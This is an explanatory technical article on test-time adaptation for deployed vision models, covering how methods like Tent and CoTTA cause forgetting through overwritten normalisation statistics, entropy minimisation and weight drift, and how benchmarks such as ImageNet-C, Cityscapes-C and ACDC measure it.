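# Test-time adaptation and catastrophic forgetting: adapting a deployed vision model without losing the task it was trained for

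## What test-time adaptation does and what it can lose

Test-time adaptation methods change a trained model while it is in use, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. They aim to keep the model accurate in conditions its training did not cover, such as fog, night or a noisy sensor. Developers first train a source model on labelled data. After deployment, an algorithm adjusts some of the model's weights, batch by batch. These adjustments often help, but they can also damage what the source model did well, and without labels the operator has no direct way to notice. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting, a term from continual learning, the study of models that train on one task after another.

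### One street, in clear weather and in fog

A semantic segmentation model in a car labels every pixel of the camera image as road, car, person, building or another class. Segmentation is one of the dense prediction tasks, which require an output for every pixel or region. Others include depth estimation and object detection. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) describes segmentation as pixel-wise classification. For each pixel, the model gives every class a probability, and the most probable class becomes the label. An image of 960 by 540 pixels therefore yields 518,400 classifications, most of them nearly identical to their neighbours.

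Suppose a person in a dark coat stands at the kerb in front of a pale wall on a clear day, and the model gives a pixel on the coat a probability of 0.98 for "person" (the figures here are invented). An hour later the car passes the same spot in fog, which makes the coat and wall almost the same grey. The model now gives the same pixel probabilities of 0.40 for "building", 0.35 for "person" and 0.25 for "pole". The correct label is still "person", because the fog has changed only the pixel values.

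The driving dataset that Sakaridis and colleagues presented in *ACDC* (2021) contains real image pairs of this sort. Each photograph taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night, has a counterpart showing roughly the same view in clear weather, according to *BTSeg* (2023), a paper on segmentation in bad weather. The clear image helps annotators label what the fog hides. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), ACDC also keeps the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard clear-weather dataset, so a model trained on one can run on the other without any change to its outputs.

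A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The relevant kind here is covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, p(x), changes while the relation between an image and its correct labels, p(y|x), stays the same. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training in clear weather followed by fog. Other kinds of shift need different remedies. For instance, adapting to fog can't make a model recognize a class that was absent from training, because the model has no output for that class. Real drives don't fit the definition of covariate shift exactly, because consecutive frames tend to show the same kinds of object, so the mix of classes changes along with the weather.

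### The setting, step by step

The model starts with the source model's weights, θ₀. Unlabelled images arrive in sequence as batches x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and for a car a batch may be a single frame. At step t, the model must use weights θₜ to predict labels for xₜ immediately. The algorithm then computes θₜ₊₁ for the next batch. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) score a model on these immediate predictions and do not let it retry earlier frames after it adapts.

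The algorithm has no labels and no access to the source data. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues give bandwidth, privacy and profit as reasons a developer might ship a model without its training set. The algorithm also isn't told when one domain, meaning a set of inputs gathered under one condition, gives way to another. It usually gets one forward and one backward pass per batch, and in the basic setting the weights never return to θ₀. Some published methods do keep a small amount of source data, which, as Maharana and colleagues point out, gives them an advantage over methods that keep none.

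Nearly every method that trains weights in use applies some version of this update:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(xₜ; θₜ)

L is a loss, a number that the algorithm is designed to reduce and can compute without labels. The gradient ∇L measures how steeply L rises as each weight increases. Subtracting the gradient moves the weights in the direction that reduces L, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. Tent, the method of Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, updates the weights after making a prediction, so the update helps only from the next batch on. The model therefore labels the first foggy frame before any foggy frame has changed its weights.

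Older approaches to the same problem prepare the model before it makes any predictions. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) compares them. Domain adaptation trains on labelled source images and unlabelled target images, so a developer preparing a model for fog must already have pictures of it. Domain generalisation trains the model to handle varied conditions, then freezes it. Source-free adaptation works without the source data, but it must process the whole target set before predicting anything, which a moving car cannot do.

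### Batch normalisation

Much of the early work adapts one type of layer. A convolutional network turns an image into channels, grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern, say a vertical edge, appears at each place. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed to rescale every channel in order to speed up training:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from each batch, over all images and positions. After training, Ioffe and Szegedy replace them with fixed values estimated from the training data, so the output for an image depends only on that image.

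In fog those fixed values no longer fit. Suppose an edge channel has mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in clear weather, and the outline of the person at the kerb produces an 8. Normalisation turns this into (8 − 4)/2 = +2, a strong signal. Fog reduces contrast, so the mean drops to 2, the standard deviation drops to 0.5, and the outline produces only a 3. The stored statistics turn that into (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5, which is below the clear-weather average. If the layer recomputes μ and σ from the foggy frame, the outline returns to (3 − 2)/0.5 = +2 without changing any learned weights. But if the layer still uses the fog statistics when the weather clears, the outline becomes (8 − 2)/0.5 = +12, far above the original +2.

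Tent re-estimates μ and σ in this way on every batch and also uses gradient descent to train γ and β, which together make up less than 1% of the weights. Segformer, the segmentation network that Wang, Fink and colleagues ran on ACDC, is a transformer with only one batch normalisation layer, so this approach can change much less of it.

### Losses that need no labels

Without labels, the usual substitute is the model's own confidence. Prediction entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

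H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c

For the clear-weather pixel, with 0.98 on "person" and the rest split evenly between the other two classes, the entropy H is about 0.11. For the foggy pixel it is about 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Tent uses entropy as its only loss. This choice rests on experiments with small, artificially corrupted photographs, in which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often right and that heavier corruption raised both entropy and error.

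The weakness of minimizing entropy is that a model can be confident and wrong. The quickest way to lower the entropy of one pixel is to put all its probability on whichever class already leads, and for the foggy coat that class is "building". To avoid this, Tent relies on all predictions in a batch sharing the same γ and β, so a change has to suit many of them at once. In segmentation, even one frame supplies hundreds of thousands of predictions.

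A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction used as if it were the correct label. A hard pseudo-label keeps only the top class, "building" in the example, while a soft one keeps the full set of probabilities q. The loss is the cross-entropy −Σ q(c) log p(c), which falls as the prediction p approaches q. When q equals p, the loss equals the entropy of p, as Wang, Fink and colleagues note. To minimize this entropy, the gradient must flow through both q and p, because it is zero if q is held fixed at p. Most methods therefore try to obtain a q that is better than p, for example by discarding uncertain predictions or by using predictions from a second, more stable copy of the model.

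### Where the setting came from

Three papers set out the problem in its present form. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019; conference version 2020), Sun, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on a second task, predicting whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The labels for this task can be generated automatically, so the model can also train on each test image before classifying it. The standard version discards the update after every image, and the online version keeps it. Tent (2021) needs no special training and works on existing models that are differentiable and output probabilities. In 2022, Wang, Fink and colleagues studied adaptation to an environment that keeps changing. They presented several domains in sequence, did not allow the model to be reset to its source version when the domain changed,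 and named the task continual test-time adaptation. Their method, CoTTA, became the standard point of comparison.

### Adapting against preserving

Test-time adaptation can improve a model's performance on new kinds of images. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues trained a segmentation model on scenes from a video game and tested it on images of real streets. Its overlap score rose from 28.8 to 31.4 with recomputed normalisation statistics and to 35.8 with Tent. In this test, however, the model adapted to the images before labelling them, which is easier than doing both during a live drive.

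Adapting a model to new conditions can make it less accurate on older ones. In *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026) trained image classifiers on a series of labelled domains and let them adapt to unlabelled images from the next domain. They then tested the classifiers on all the domains with the newly estimated statistics in place. Averaged over six benchmarks, accuracy on the new domain rose from 30.4% to 56.4%, while accuracy on the earlier domains fell from 50.6% to 39.3%. Accuracy fell most, by 27.5 points, on the domain the classifier had learned last. The figure for each benchmark is the median over up to 18 adaptation methods, so one badly tuned method cannot account for the drop.

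Researchers call this the tradeoff between plasticity, the capacity to change, and stability, the capacity to keep what was already learned. The term "forgetting" is imprecise because it covers three losses that need different tests.

Adaptation can make a model less accurate on the source domain. When a car drives out of fog, for example, the adapted model may label the sunny street worse than the source model would have. Niu and colleagues use "forgetting" in this sense in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022). To measure it, a tester has to run the adapted model on clear images, since the stream may contain none.

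**Loss on earlier target domains.** The car drives through fog, then at night, then through fog again, and its model performs worse in the second fog than it did by the end of the first. Maharana and colleagues also count this as forgetting, but note that most methods are designed to protect the source model's abilities.

A model can lose accuracy on the current stream even if no old condition returns. In error accumulation, wrong pseudo-labels produce a bad update, and the worse model then produces more wrong pseudo-labels. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) calls it collapse when the adapted model becomes less accurate than the unchanged source model.

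One well-known result shows how easily different kinds of loss can be confused. Wang, Fink and colleagues ran a segmentation model through a sequence of fog, night, rain and snow ten times and scored it by mIoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes. With Tent, the score in fog fell from 69.0 in the first round to 66.5 in the fourth, 64.2 in the seventh and 61.8 in the tenth. The unchanged source model scored 69.1 in fog, so adaptation had gained nothing there. The model lost ability it had from the start, although the decline looks like forgetting something learned in fog. The experiment doesn't measure loss on the source domain, because the sequence never included clear weather.

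The same paper reports a purer case of error accumulation. The test used CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, and each kind appeared only once. On the first corruption, Tent had 37.2% error, against 73.0% for the source model. By the last, Tent's error had risen to 90.4%, while the source model's was 41.2%.

These failures are not inevitable. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports a long-stream test of Tent and of Niu and colleagues' method on the related set CIFAR-10-C, and neither showed signs of collapse at the length tested. Length matters, though, since Sójka and colleagues found methods that held up on the usual sequence but collapsed when it was repeated twenty times. Sun and colleagues suggested that forgetting does no harm and might even be useful, because a model that forgets the training domain is free to fit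 the present one. That was a fair conclusion in their experiments, where the training domain no longer mattered once the corrupted images began, but a car's vision model needs the training domain again when the car leaves the fog.

### What continual learning does not share

Test-time adaptation takes its vocabulary from continual learning, which is an easier problem in several respects. In continual learning, each new task comes with labels, so the training signal is correct even when it pulls the model away from older tasks. Training may go over the data many times and mix in stored examples from old tasks, and it is usually clear when a new task begins. The model forgets tasks it was once trained on. In continual test-time adaptation, training is over before the stream starts, and Maharana and colleagues describe what is at risk as the general competence that developers checked in the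 source model before they released it.

A second difference is that the loss is reversible, which the word "catastrophic" tends to hide. The operator can keep a copy of the source weights and reload it at any time. The risk is to the labels that the running model gives after it goes wrong and before a person or an automatic rule restores those weights. Reloading also discards whatever the model had gained by adapting to current conditions, such as fog, so the timing matters. On CIFAR-10-C, Wang, Fink and colleagues reset one version of Tent at each change of corruption, using timing information that would not normally be available. Its average error was 18.6%. Without the resets it was 20.7%, slightly worse than the 20.4% they got by recomputing the normalisation statistics with no training.

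## Why adaptation damages what the model knew

Continual parameter updates, to which Maharana and colleagues attribute catastrophic forgetting, are only part of the explanation. A network with batch normalisation can lose much of its clear-weather accuracy before any trained weight changes, because statistics from foggy images have replaced the means and variances its layers use. Once adaptation also updates the weights, the usual losses reinforce wrong predictions as readily as right ones, and thousands of small updates can move the weights away from values that suited the source domain. An operator needs to know the cause, since restoring the stored statistics fixes the normalisation problem but doesn't reverse changes to the weights.

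### Overwritten normalisation statistics

Suppose a channel's values have mean 0 and variance 1 in clear weather, and mean 2 and variance 4 in fog. The learned scale stays at 1 and the learned shift at 0. Normalizing with fog statistics turns a fog value of 4 into (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which correctly marks it as one standard deviation above the fog average. A clear-weather value of 1 is also one standard deviation above its own average, and normalizing with clear-weather statistics leaves it at 1. Normalizing that same value with fog statistics gives (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, so a value that is above average for clear weather now looks below average.

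The same formula moves the mean of the channel's clear-weather values from 0 to −1 and reduces their standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. Many networks follow normalisation with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the values follow a bell curve, half of them normally pass through. With fog statistics, only clear-weather values above 2 pass through, about 2.3% of them, so the channel outputs almost nothing but zeros on a clear day. Similar errors occur in other channels and in the layers that follow.

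Restoring the old statistics undoes this loss completely, because no learned weight has changed. With mean 0 and variance 1 back in place, the value 1 comes out as 1 again. Otherwise, how long the damage lasts depends on how the layer estimates its statistics. Tent recomputes them from every batch, so they match clear frames again from the first clear batch. A running average recovers more slowly. If each new frame counts for 10% of the average, fog still makes up about 35% of it after ten clear frames and 12% after twenty. If adaptation stops while the car is in fog and the layer keeps the fog statistics, the mismatch lasts until someone replaces them.

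### Measuring the damage

Li Combeau and colleagues created this last case in the experiment described earlier. Their classifier adapted during a "preview", a single pass over the next domain's unlabelled images. Adaptation then stopped, and every test image, whatever its domain, was processed using the statistics estimated during the preview. Afterwards the classifier trained on labelled images of the previewed domain, and the cycle repeated.

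The averages given earlier came from convolutional networks (ResNets), but the researchers also tested a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives the results on each benchmark for models that store no old training images. Each figure for the adapted model is a median over adaptation methods.

| Benchmark | What changes between domains | ResNet, accuracy on new domain | ResNet, change on latest trained domain | ViT, accuracy on new domain | ViT, change on latest trained domain |
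|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 15 corruptions | noise, blur, weather, compression | 45.8 → 68.7 | −22.0 | 64.2 → 68.2 | −0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, clean then corrupted | clean images, then five corruptions | 32.7 → 69.2 | −31.7 | 67.0 → 68.2 | −0.1 |
| Imagenette, clean then corrupted | clean images, then five corruptions | 19.3 → 75.1 | −64.7 | 93.0 → 93.2 | 0 |
| ImageNet, 15 corruptions | noise, blur, weather, compression | 16.2 → 40.7 | −26.4 | 48.7 → 58.3 | −2.2 |
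| DomainNet | style, such as photograph or sketch | 24.4 → 39.7 | −20.5 | 53.7 → 53.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 groups | which sub-class stands for each group | 43.8 → 44.7 | 0 | 54.1 → 54.6 | 0 |

Adaptation lowered the ResNets' performance on the latest trained domain by an average of 27.5 points, but the effect varied widely between benchmarks. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they lost almost 65 points. On the benchmark that changes the sub-class, for example from one kind of flower to another, they gained less than a point. This pattern fits the normalisation account, because new content in the same photographic style should leave the channel statistics roughly unchanged.

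Stronger evidence comes from a control in which the researchers sorted the test images into single-domain batches and normalised each batch with its own statistics, leaving the rest of the adapted network unchanged. The loss on the latest trained domain fell from 27.5 points to 0.6. The 0.6 comes from two adaptation methods and the 27.5 is a median over up to 18, but the drop is far too large for this mismatch to explain.

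In the same control, accuracy on all trained domains reached 64.7%, compared with 50.6% for the model that never adapted. This is because ordinary training also overwrites the statistics. Without a buffer of old images, the stored means and variances follow the last domain the model trained on, so the model was already using the wrong statistics for older domains before it adapted. Much of the apparent forgetting in these networks is therefore a normalisation error.

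Lowering the learning rate did not help much. On CIFAR-100 with 15 corruptions, Li Combeau and colleagues ran Tent at its usual learning rate and at one fifty times smaller. The average score across all domains was 42.0 at the usual rate and 43.8 at the lower one, compared with 48.6 without adaptation. If weight updates had caused most of the damage, such a large reduction should have removed most of it.

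Another experiment used street scenes and DeepLabV3+, a convolutional segmentation network with batch normalisation. The network was trained on clear-weather Cityscapes images and then adapted to foggy images from ACDC. Its mIoU on clear images fell from 74.5 to 62.8 with a method that recomputes statistics without any training, and to 62.1 with Tent. With CoTTA, which leaves the stored statistics unchanged, it was 74.6.

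All these losses come from a harsh test, in which the model processes clear images using statistics frozen on fog. When the ResNets instead computed their statistics from each test batch, with all domains shuffled together, the average loss on the latest trained domain was about 8 points. A car's camera sees one kind of weather at a time, so a system that recomputes its statistics on every frame is closer to the control with the 0.6-point loss. The large losses apply to a system that adapts for a while and then stops, or whose running average lags behind changes in the weather.

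### Networks without batch normalisation

A ViT uses layer normalisation, which computes a mean and variance from the features of each image patch and stores neither. Clear frames are therefore never normalised with statistics from fog, the main cause of the ResNet losses, so little can be inferred about transformers from the 27.5-point figure. In the ViT results, the median loss on the latest trained domain was 2.2 points on corrupted ImageNet images and at most 0.6 elsewhere. Segformer, the segmentation transformer with batch normalisation only in its output head, behaved similarly on Cityscapes and ACDC. Its mIoU over trained and new conditions was 65.8 without adaptation and 65.7 with either recomputed statistics or Tent. DeepLabV3+ fell from 52.8 to 46.9 with recomputed statistics and to 46.3 with Tent.

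The ViTs also gained less accuracy on the new domain, an average of 2.6 points across the six benchmarks compared with 26 for the ResNets, partly because they started at about 63% instead of 30%. Short previews may have limited both the gains and the losses. When Li Combeau and colleagues lengthened the preview on CIFAR-100 from 500 to 5,000 images, the ViT's gain grew from 2.2 to 5.8 points. The small losses were measured on short previews, whereas a car produces streams far longer than even 5,000 images.

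A single method can also do far worse than the median. On CIFAR-100 with 15 corruptions, CoTTA lowered the ViT's overall score from 65.6 to about 3. The ViT had no stored statistics to overwrite, so the damage must have come from changes to its weights.

### How minimising entropy reinforces mistakes

A classifier turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Raising the score of class k raises pₖ at the rate pₖ(1 − pₖ) and lowers every other probability p_c at the rate p_c pₖ. To find the effect on the entropy H = −Σ p_c log p_c, apply the chain rule:

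dH/dzₖ = −Σ (log p_c + 1) · dp_c/dzₖ = −pₖ (log pₖ + H)

The "+1" drops out because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes cancel.

If a model gives two classes probabilities p = (0.6, 0.4), the entropy is 0.673, and its gradient is −0.097 for the first score and +0.097 for the second. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so it raises the first score and lowers the second. A step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, gives p = (0.646, 0.354). The formula doesn't use the correct label, so the step is the same whichever class is correct. It improves the prediction if that is the first class, but if it is the second, the step lowers the correct class's probability by almost five percentage points, and the next step will lower it further.

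The strength of the push depends on confidence. With two classes it equals p₁p₂ log(p₁/p₂), which is zero at an even split, peaks at about 0.22 when the leading class has 82% probability, and falls to 0.05 at 99%. A fairly confident mistake therefore gets more than twice the push of the 60% prediction above. A nearly certain mistake gets almost no push in either direction, so it stays. With a hard pseudo-label, the push at 60% is 0.4, four times that of entropy, and it shrinks steadily as confidence rises.

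With more classes, a step raises the score of every class whose probability exceeds exp(−H). For the foggy coat pixel, with 0.40 on "building", 0.35 on "person" and 0.25 on "pole", this threshold is 0.339. "Person" is just above it, so its score rises a little, but the score for "building" rises six times as much. The first steps therefore move probability from "pole" to "building" and barely change the probability of "person". As the entropy falls, the threshold rises past 0.35, and the score for "person" then starts to fall too.

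Minimising entropy can also produce a useless model. Entropy is zero whenever one class has all the probability, whether or not that class is correct, so a model that labels every pixel "road" with complete certainty gets the same perfect score as one that is certain and right. Such a solution can be easy to reach. The shift β in a late normalisation layer adds the same amount to a channel for every input, so if that channel counts in favour of "road", raising β makes the model more likely to label every pixel "road". Small classes do little to prevent this because the loss is averaged over pixels, and a person who covers 1% of them gets only 1% of the weight.

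Adaptation can improve accuracy even when the model's initial predictions are all wrong. Its success therefore doesn't depend only on whether most predictions are right, as the evidence so far might suggest. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) showed this in *The Entropy Enigma*. They took ImageNet photographs with moderate Gaussian noise, removed every image that the classifier already got right, and let Tent adapt to the rest. Accuracy on separate held-out images rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when Tent used all the images. When they also removed every image whose correct label was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy still rose by 7.9 points.

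The gradient above holds for a single prediction in isolation, but a real update changes weights that all images share. The update can improve predictions on other images even when it worsens the one that produced it. This weakens the argument that adaptation must do harm once the pseudo-labels are poor. But the experiment covered only 1,000 updates on one kind of noise, so it doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless in general.

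### Drift in the shared weights

The effect of a fog update on clear-weather performance follows from a first-order approximation. Let g_fog be the gradient of the adaptation loss on a foggy frame, and let g_clear be the gradient of the true, labelled loss on clear images. Then

L_clear(θ − α g_fog) ≈ L_clear(θ) − α (g_clear · g_fog)

The last term is the dot product of the two gradients. When it is positive, moving the weights in broadly the same direction reduces both losses, so learning from fog also helps in clear weather. When it is negative, each fog update slightly increases the clear-weather loss. One step has little effect, but during an hour of fog the stream contains no clear frames to counteract these updates, so steps that share a direction add up.

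Li Combeau and colleagues found an effect of this kind while developing DOSE, a remedy that stores each domain's normalisation statistics and reapplies them when images from that domain return. They used Tent to adapt the model to corrupted CIFAR-100 images, without a buffer, and measured accuracy on the first two domains after the third preview. Accuracy was 10.2% when each round of labelled training started from the adapted weights, and 57.3% when it started from a copy saved before the preview. Shortening the previews from 5,000 images to 1,000 raised accuracy with the adapted weights to 45.3%, so the damage grew with the amount of adaptation.

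The low figure depended on combining old statistics with new weights. With the adapted weights but without the stored statistics, accuracy was 54.2%. A layer's stored mean and variance describe the outputs of earlier layers, so they no longer match the layer's inputs once those earlier layers change. Restoring overwritten statistics alone therefore works only if the weights are still the ones used to compute them. Otherwise, the operator has to restore both together.

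### Early gains and late losses

Press and colleagues studied what long adaptation does inside a network by tracking the embeddings of test images, the lists of numbers that a classifier computes just before its final layer. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 updates on each of many corrupted versions of ImageNet. A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 50,000 frames in under half an hour.

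For this analysis, the researchers kept 16 easily distinguished classes, about a fifth of the images, and sorted the embeddings into 16 clusters. They used a silhouette score to measure how tight and well separated the clusters were. They also matched each cluster with the average embedding of a class of clean images and took the mean distance between the matched pairs, which they call the shift distance.

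Accuracy first rose and then fell. In both phases the clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases. During the rise they also stayed close to the clean-image averages, and datasets whose clusters tightened more tended to gain more accuracy (correlation 0.70). During the fall the clusters moved away from those averages, and accuracy tended to drop more when they moved farther (correlation −0.79). This is consistent with how Tent works, because it never trains the final layer. That layer divides the embedding space into classes according to where the training images lay, so it will misclassify a tight cluster of foggy pedestrians that has moved into the region for buildings.

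The account also explains why a falling loss is poor evidence that adaptation is helping. Entropy minimisation tightens clusters and makes predictions more confident in both the helpful and harmful phases.

These results describe an observed pattern that has not been proved to hold in general. The researchers used accuracy to split each run into phases, which requires labels, and the length of the first phase varied by dataset. The correlation across datasets also doesn't establish that the shift distance causes the loss, since some other change in the weights could produce both. The measurements come from Tent on one convolutional architecture, classifying whole images under one corruption at a time. It is not known whether the embeddings of single pixels in a street scene follow the same course, or what happens when the weather changes before the turning point.

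### A mathematical model of collapse

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, prove theorems for a much simpler classifier. They say a model has collapsed when the probability that it predicts some classes has gone to zero, even though those classes still occur in the data. This is a narrower definition than performing worse than the source model.

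Their model has two classes of numbers. Class 0 follows a bell curve around μ₀ and class 1 a bell curve around μ₁. The classifier starts with perfect estimates of each class's mean and variance. It assigns each new number to the class under which that number is more probable, then moves that class's estimates a fraction α of the way towards the mean and variance of the numbers it has just assigned to the class. The researchers introduce errors by relabelling some members of class 1 as class 0, and ε is the share of numbers labelled 0 that really belong to class 1.

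The numbers labelled 0 then have the average (1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₁, so each update pulls the estimate for class 0 towards class 1. Let d be the expected distance between that estimate and μ₁, and p₀ the true share of class 0. The main theorem states

dₜ − dₜ₋₁ ≤ α p₀ ( |μ₀ − μ₁| − dₜ₋₁ / (1 − εₜ) )

Suppose the means are 0 and 2, the classes are equally common and α is 0.05. The distance starts at 2. With ε at 0.1, the bracket is 2 − 2/0.9 = −0.22, so the distance shrinks by at least 0.0056 per step. At a distance of 1.8 the bracket reaches zero, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the estimate will move. For the distance to keep shrinking, ε has to rise above 0.1. A steady error rate therefore shifts the estimate by a limited amount, and collapse requires an error rate that keeps rising. After collapse, ε equals 0.5, the estimated mean for class 0 is 1, halfway between the true means, and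 every number is assigned to class 0.

In a simulation with these values, Hoang and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the correctly labelled members of class 1 at every step. ε rose even though the flipping rate stayed constant. As the estimate for class 0 spread towards class 1, the classifier itself assigned more of class 1's members to class 0, and the two classes merged. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate.

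This model differs from a deep network in several ways. The mix of classes and the data never change, and weather is only an assumed cause of the errors. All errors go in one direction, and the formula for the average treats the mislabelled numbers as a random sample of class 1. A real classifier errs mostly on cases near the boundary, which would shift the estimate less. Each class also has its own mean and variance, whereas classes in a deep network share weights. Most importantly, the theorem takes the sequence of error rates as given. It shows that the model collapses if ε rises fast enough for long enough, but it does not show whether Tent or any other method will make ε rise, or after how many frames.

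The theorem includes the distance between the class means, which suggests that similar classes will merge first. Hoang and colleagues saw this in a real network when they presented the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C twenty times to RoTTA, a method in which one copy of the network supplies training targets for another. RoTTA's error was 24.6% in the first round, passed the source model's 43.5% in the seventh and reached 70.3% in the twentieth. By then the network labeled almost every animal "deer" and vehicles in general "airplane". The classes that merged were largely those that the source model had already represented in similar ways. In a street scene, the same could happen to "bus" and "truck" or to "person" and "rider".

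Besides repeating, the stream in that test showed only a few classes at a time, much as motorway footage contains no pedestrians for long stretches. Several methods built for well-mixed streams failed in the first round. CoTTA began at 82.2% error, almost twice that of the unchanged source model.

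## Building a test that shows both adaptation and forgetting

The failures a test can detect depend on its images, their order and the scores the tester computes. In the test by Hoang and colleagues, a single round would have shown only RoTTA's gain. Even all twenty rounds could not show whether performance on clean images had dropped, because the stream contained only corrupted ones.

### Corrupted copies of clean images

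Most published tests use corruption benchmarks, in which a program adds noise, blur, weather or compression effects to clean images. The original is ImageNet-C. To build it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption to the validation photographs of ImageNet, each at five levels of severity. Every photograph therefore has 75 altered versions. The types fall into four groups:

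- noise: Gaussian noise (typical of low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels, as from bit errors)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital effects: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The routines include randomness where possible, so the fog pattern, for example, differs from image to image. The labels carry over from the clean photographs, so the benchmark needs no new labeling.

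Hendrycks and Dietterich meant ImageNet-C for testing models that were already trained, and they discouraged training on its 15 corruption types. Test-time adaptation does train on them, though without labels and only as the images arrive. The advice still matters for tuning, because a developer who picks a learning rate by its labelled score on the 15 corruptions has used the test labels to tune the method. ImageNet-C includes one extra corruption per group for further experiments, and these are better suited to tuning.

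The original ImageNet-C scoring adds up a model's errors over all five severities and divides by the errors of an older network, AlexNet, so that hard and easy corruptions count about equally. Work on adaptation usually drops both steps. *Dance Across Shifts* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the common protocol, in which the 15 corruption types arrive one after another at severity 5 and each prediction is scored as it is made. Its source model's error ranged from 31.7% on brightness to 78.1% on contrast, so a plain average mixes corruptions of very different difficulty.

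Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the method to dense prediction with Pascal-C, Coco-C and Cityscapes-C. Standard object detectors kept as little as 30–60% of their original performance on the corrupted images. For segmentation, Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, used 19 types of corruption, including more realistic camera noise and the distortion of a real lens. Lens distortion moves pixels, so they distorted the label maps along with the images. The elastic distortion in the original set of corruptions needs the same treatment, or the score will count some correct predictions as errors.

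Papers use the name "Cityscapes-C" for different tests, so their scores are not comparable. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, use 15 corruption types at severity 3, because Michaelis and colleagues had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. Song, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *EcoTTA*, use only brightness, fog, frost and snow. *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* (2024) adds a second corrupted set, with corruptions chosen to differ from those in the first.

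Synthetic corruption has the advantage of keeping the scene fixed. Cityscapes has 2,975 training images and 500 validation images, and each validation scene exists both clean and in every corrupted form. If the score drops between two versions, the corruption must be the cause. A tester can also compare predictions for the same person at the kerb, pixel by pixel, in clear weather and in fog.

The same property has a drawback. In ten rounds of the four-weather test by Song and colleagues, the model adapts to each of the 500 scenes forty times, so some of its gain may depend on those particular streets. If the tester then checks for forgetting on the clean versions of the same scenes, the model's score on that check benefits too. Using half the scenes for the stream and the other half for checks avoids the problem.

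### Real and simulated weather

Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether scores on synthetic corruptions predict scores in real weather. They evaluated a range of segmentation models trained on Cityscapes on both Cityscapes-C and ACDC, then computed the linear correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.759 when the synthetic scores were averaged over all 15 corruptions. Scores on synthetic snow correlated strongly with scores in real snow (0.867), but synthetic fog correlated only weakly with real fog (0.349), as did brightness with night (0.270). Frost scores correlated better with real fog scores (0.680) than synthetic fog scores did.

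One plausible reason is that the fog routine ignores depth. It lays a random pattern over a flat image, whereas real fog obscures a distant pedestrian more than a near one. Two of the four corruptions in the test by Song and colleagues are therefore among the weakest stand-ins for real conditions. The overall correlation supports using Cityscapes-C to compare source models. But because the models in this comparison were frozen, the correlation doesn't show that an adaptation method that works on Cityscapes-C will also work on ACDC.

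ACDC's photographs include effects that no corruption routine adds. Snow hides the kerb, wet asphalt reflects headlights, and fewer people may be out walking. These differences make the scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model scores 75 on Cityscapes and 60 on ACDC's foggy images. Fog may explain only part of the gap, since the streets, cameras and mix of objects also differ. The clear-weather photographs that accompany ACDC can help separate these causes if the tester has labels for those photographs. Held-out Cityscapes images are better for measuring source performance in the strict sense because they match the training data.

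Simulators can label every image exactly and change the weather gradually. For their segmentation test, Sójka and colleagues used CarlaTTA, a simulated driving dataset. Its "day2night" sequence starts in clear daylight, like the source model's training images, and gradually turns to night. They repeated the sequence 20 times, so each new round begins with a return to the source domain. Testers can check for source forgetting by scoring those opening frames separately, since a single score for the round mixes them with the night frames. SHIFT is another simulated driving dataset with gradual changes. Success on either dataset shows that a method copes with gradual change in rendered images, but its performance in real darkness still has to be tested separately.

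### The order of the stream

Wang, Fink and colleagues introduced the standard stream, a fixed sequence of equally long domains with abrupt changes between them. Each image is drawn independently within its domain. Maharana and colleagues report that domains usually have 10,000 images per corruption for the CIFAR sets and 5,000 for ImageNet-C, so one round of ImageNet-C has 75,000 images.

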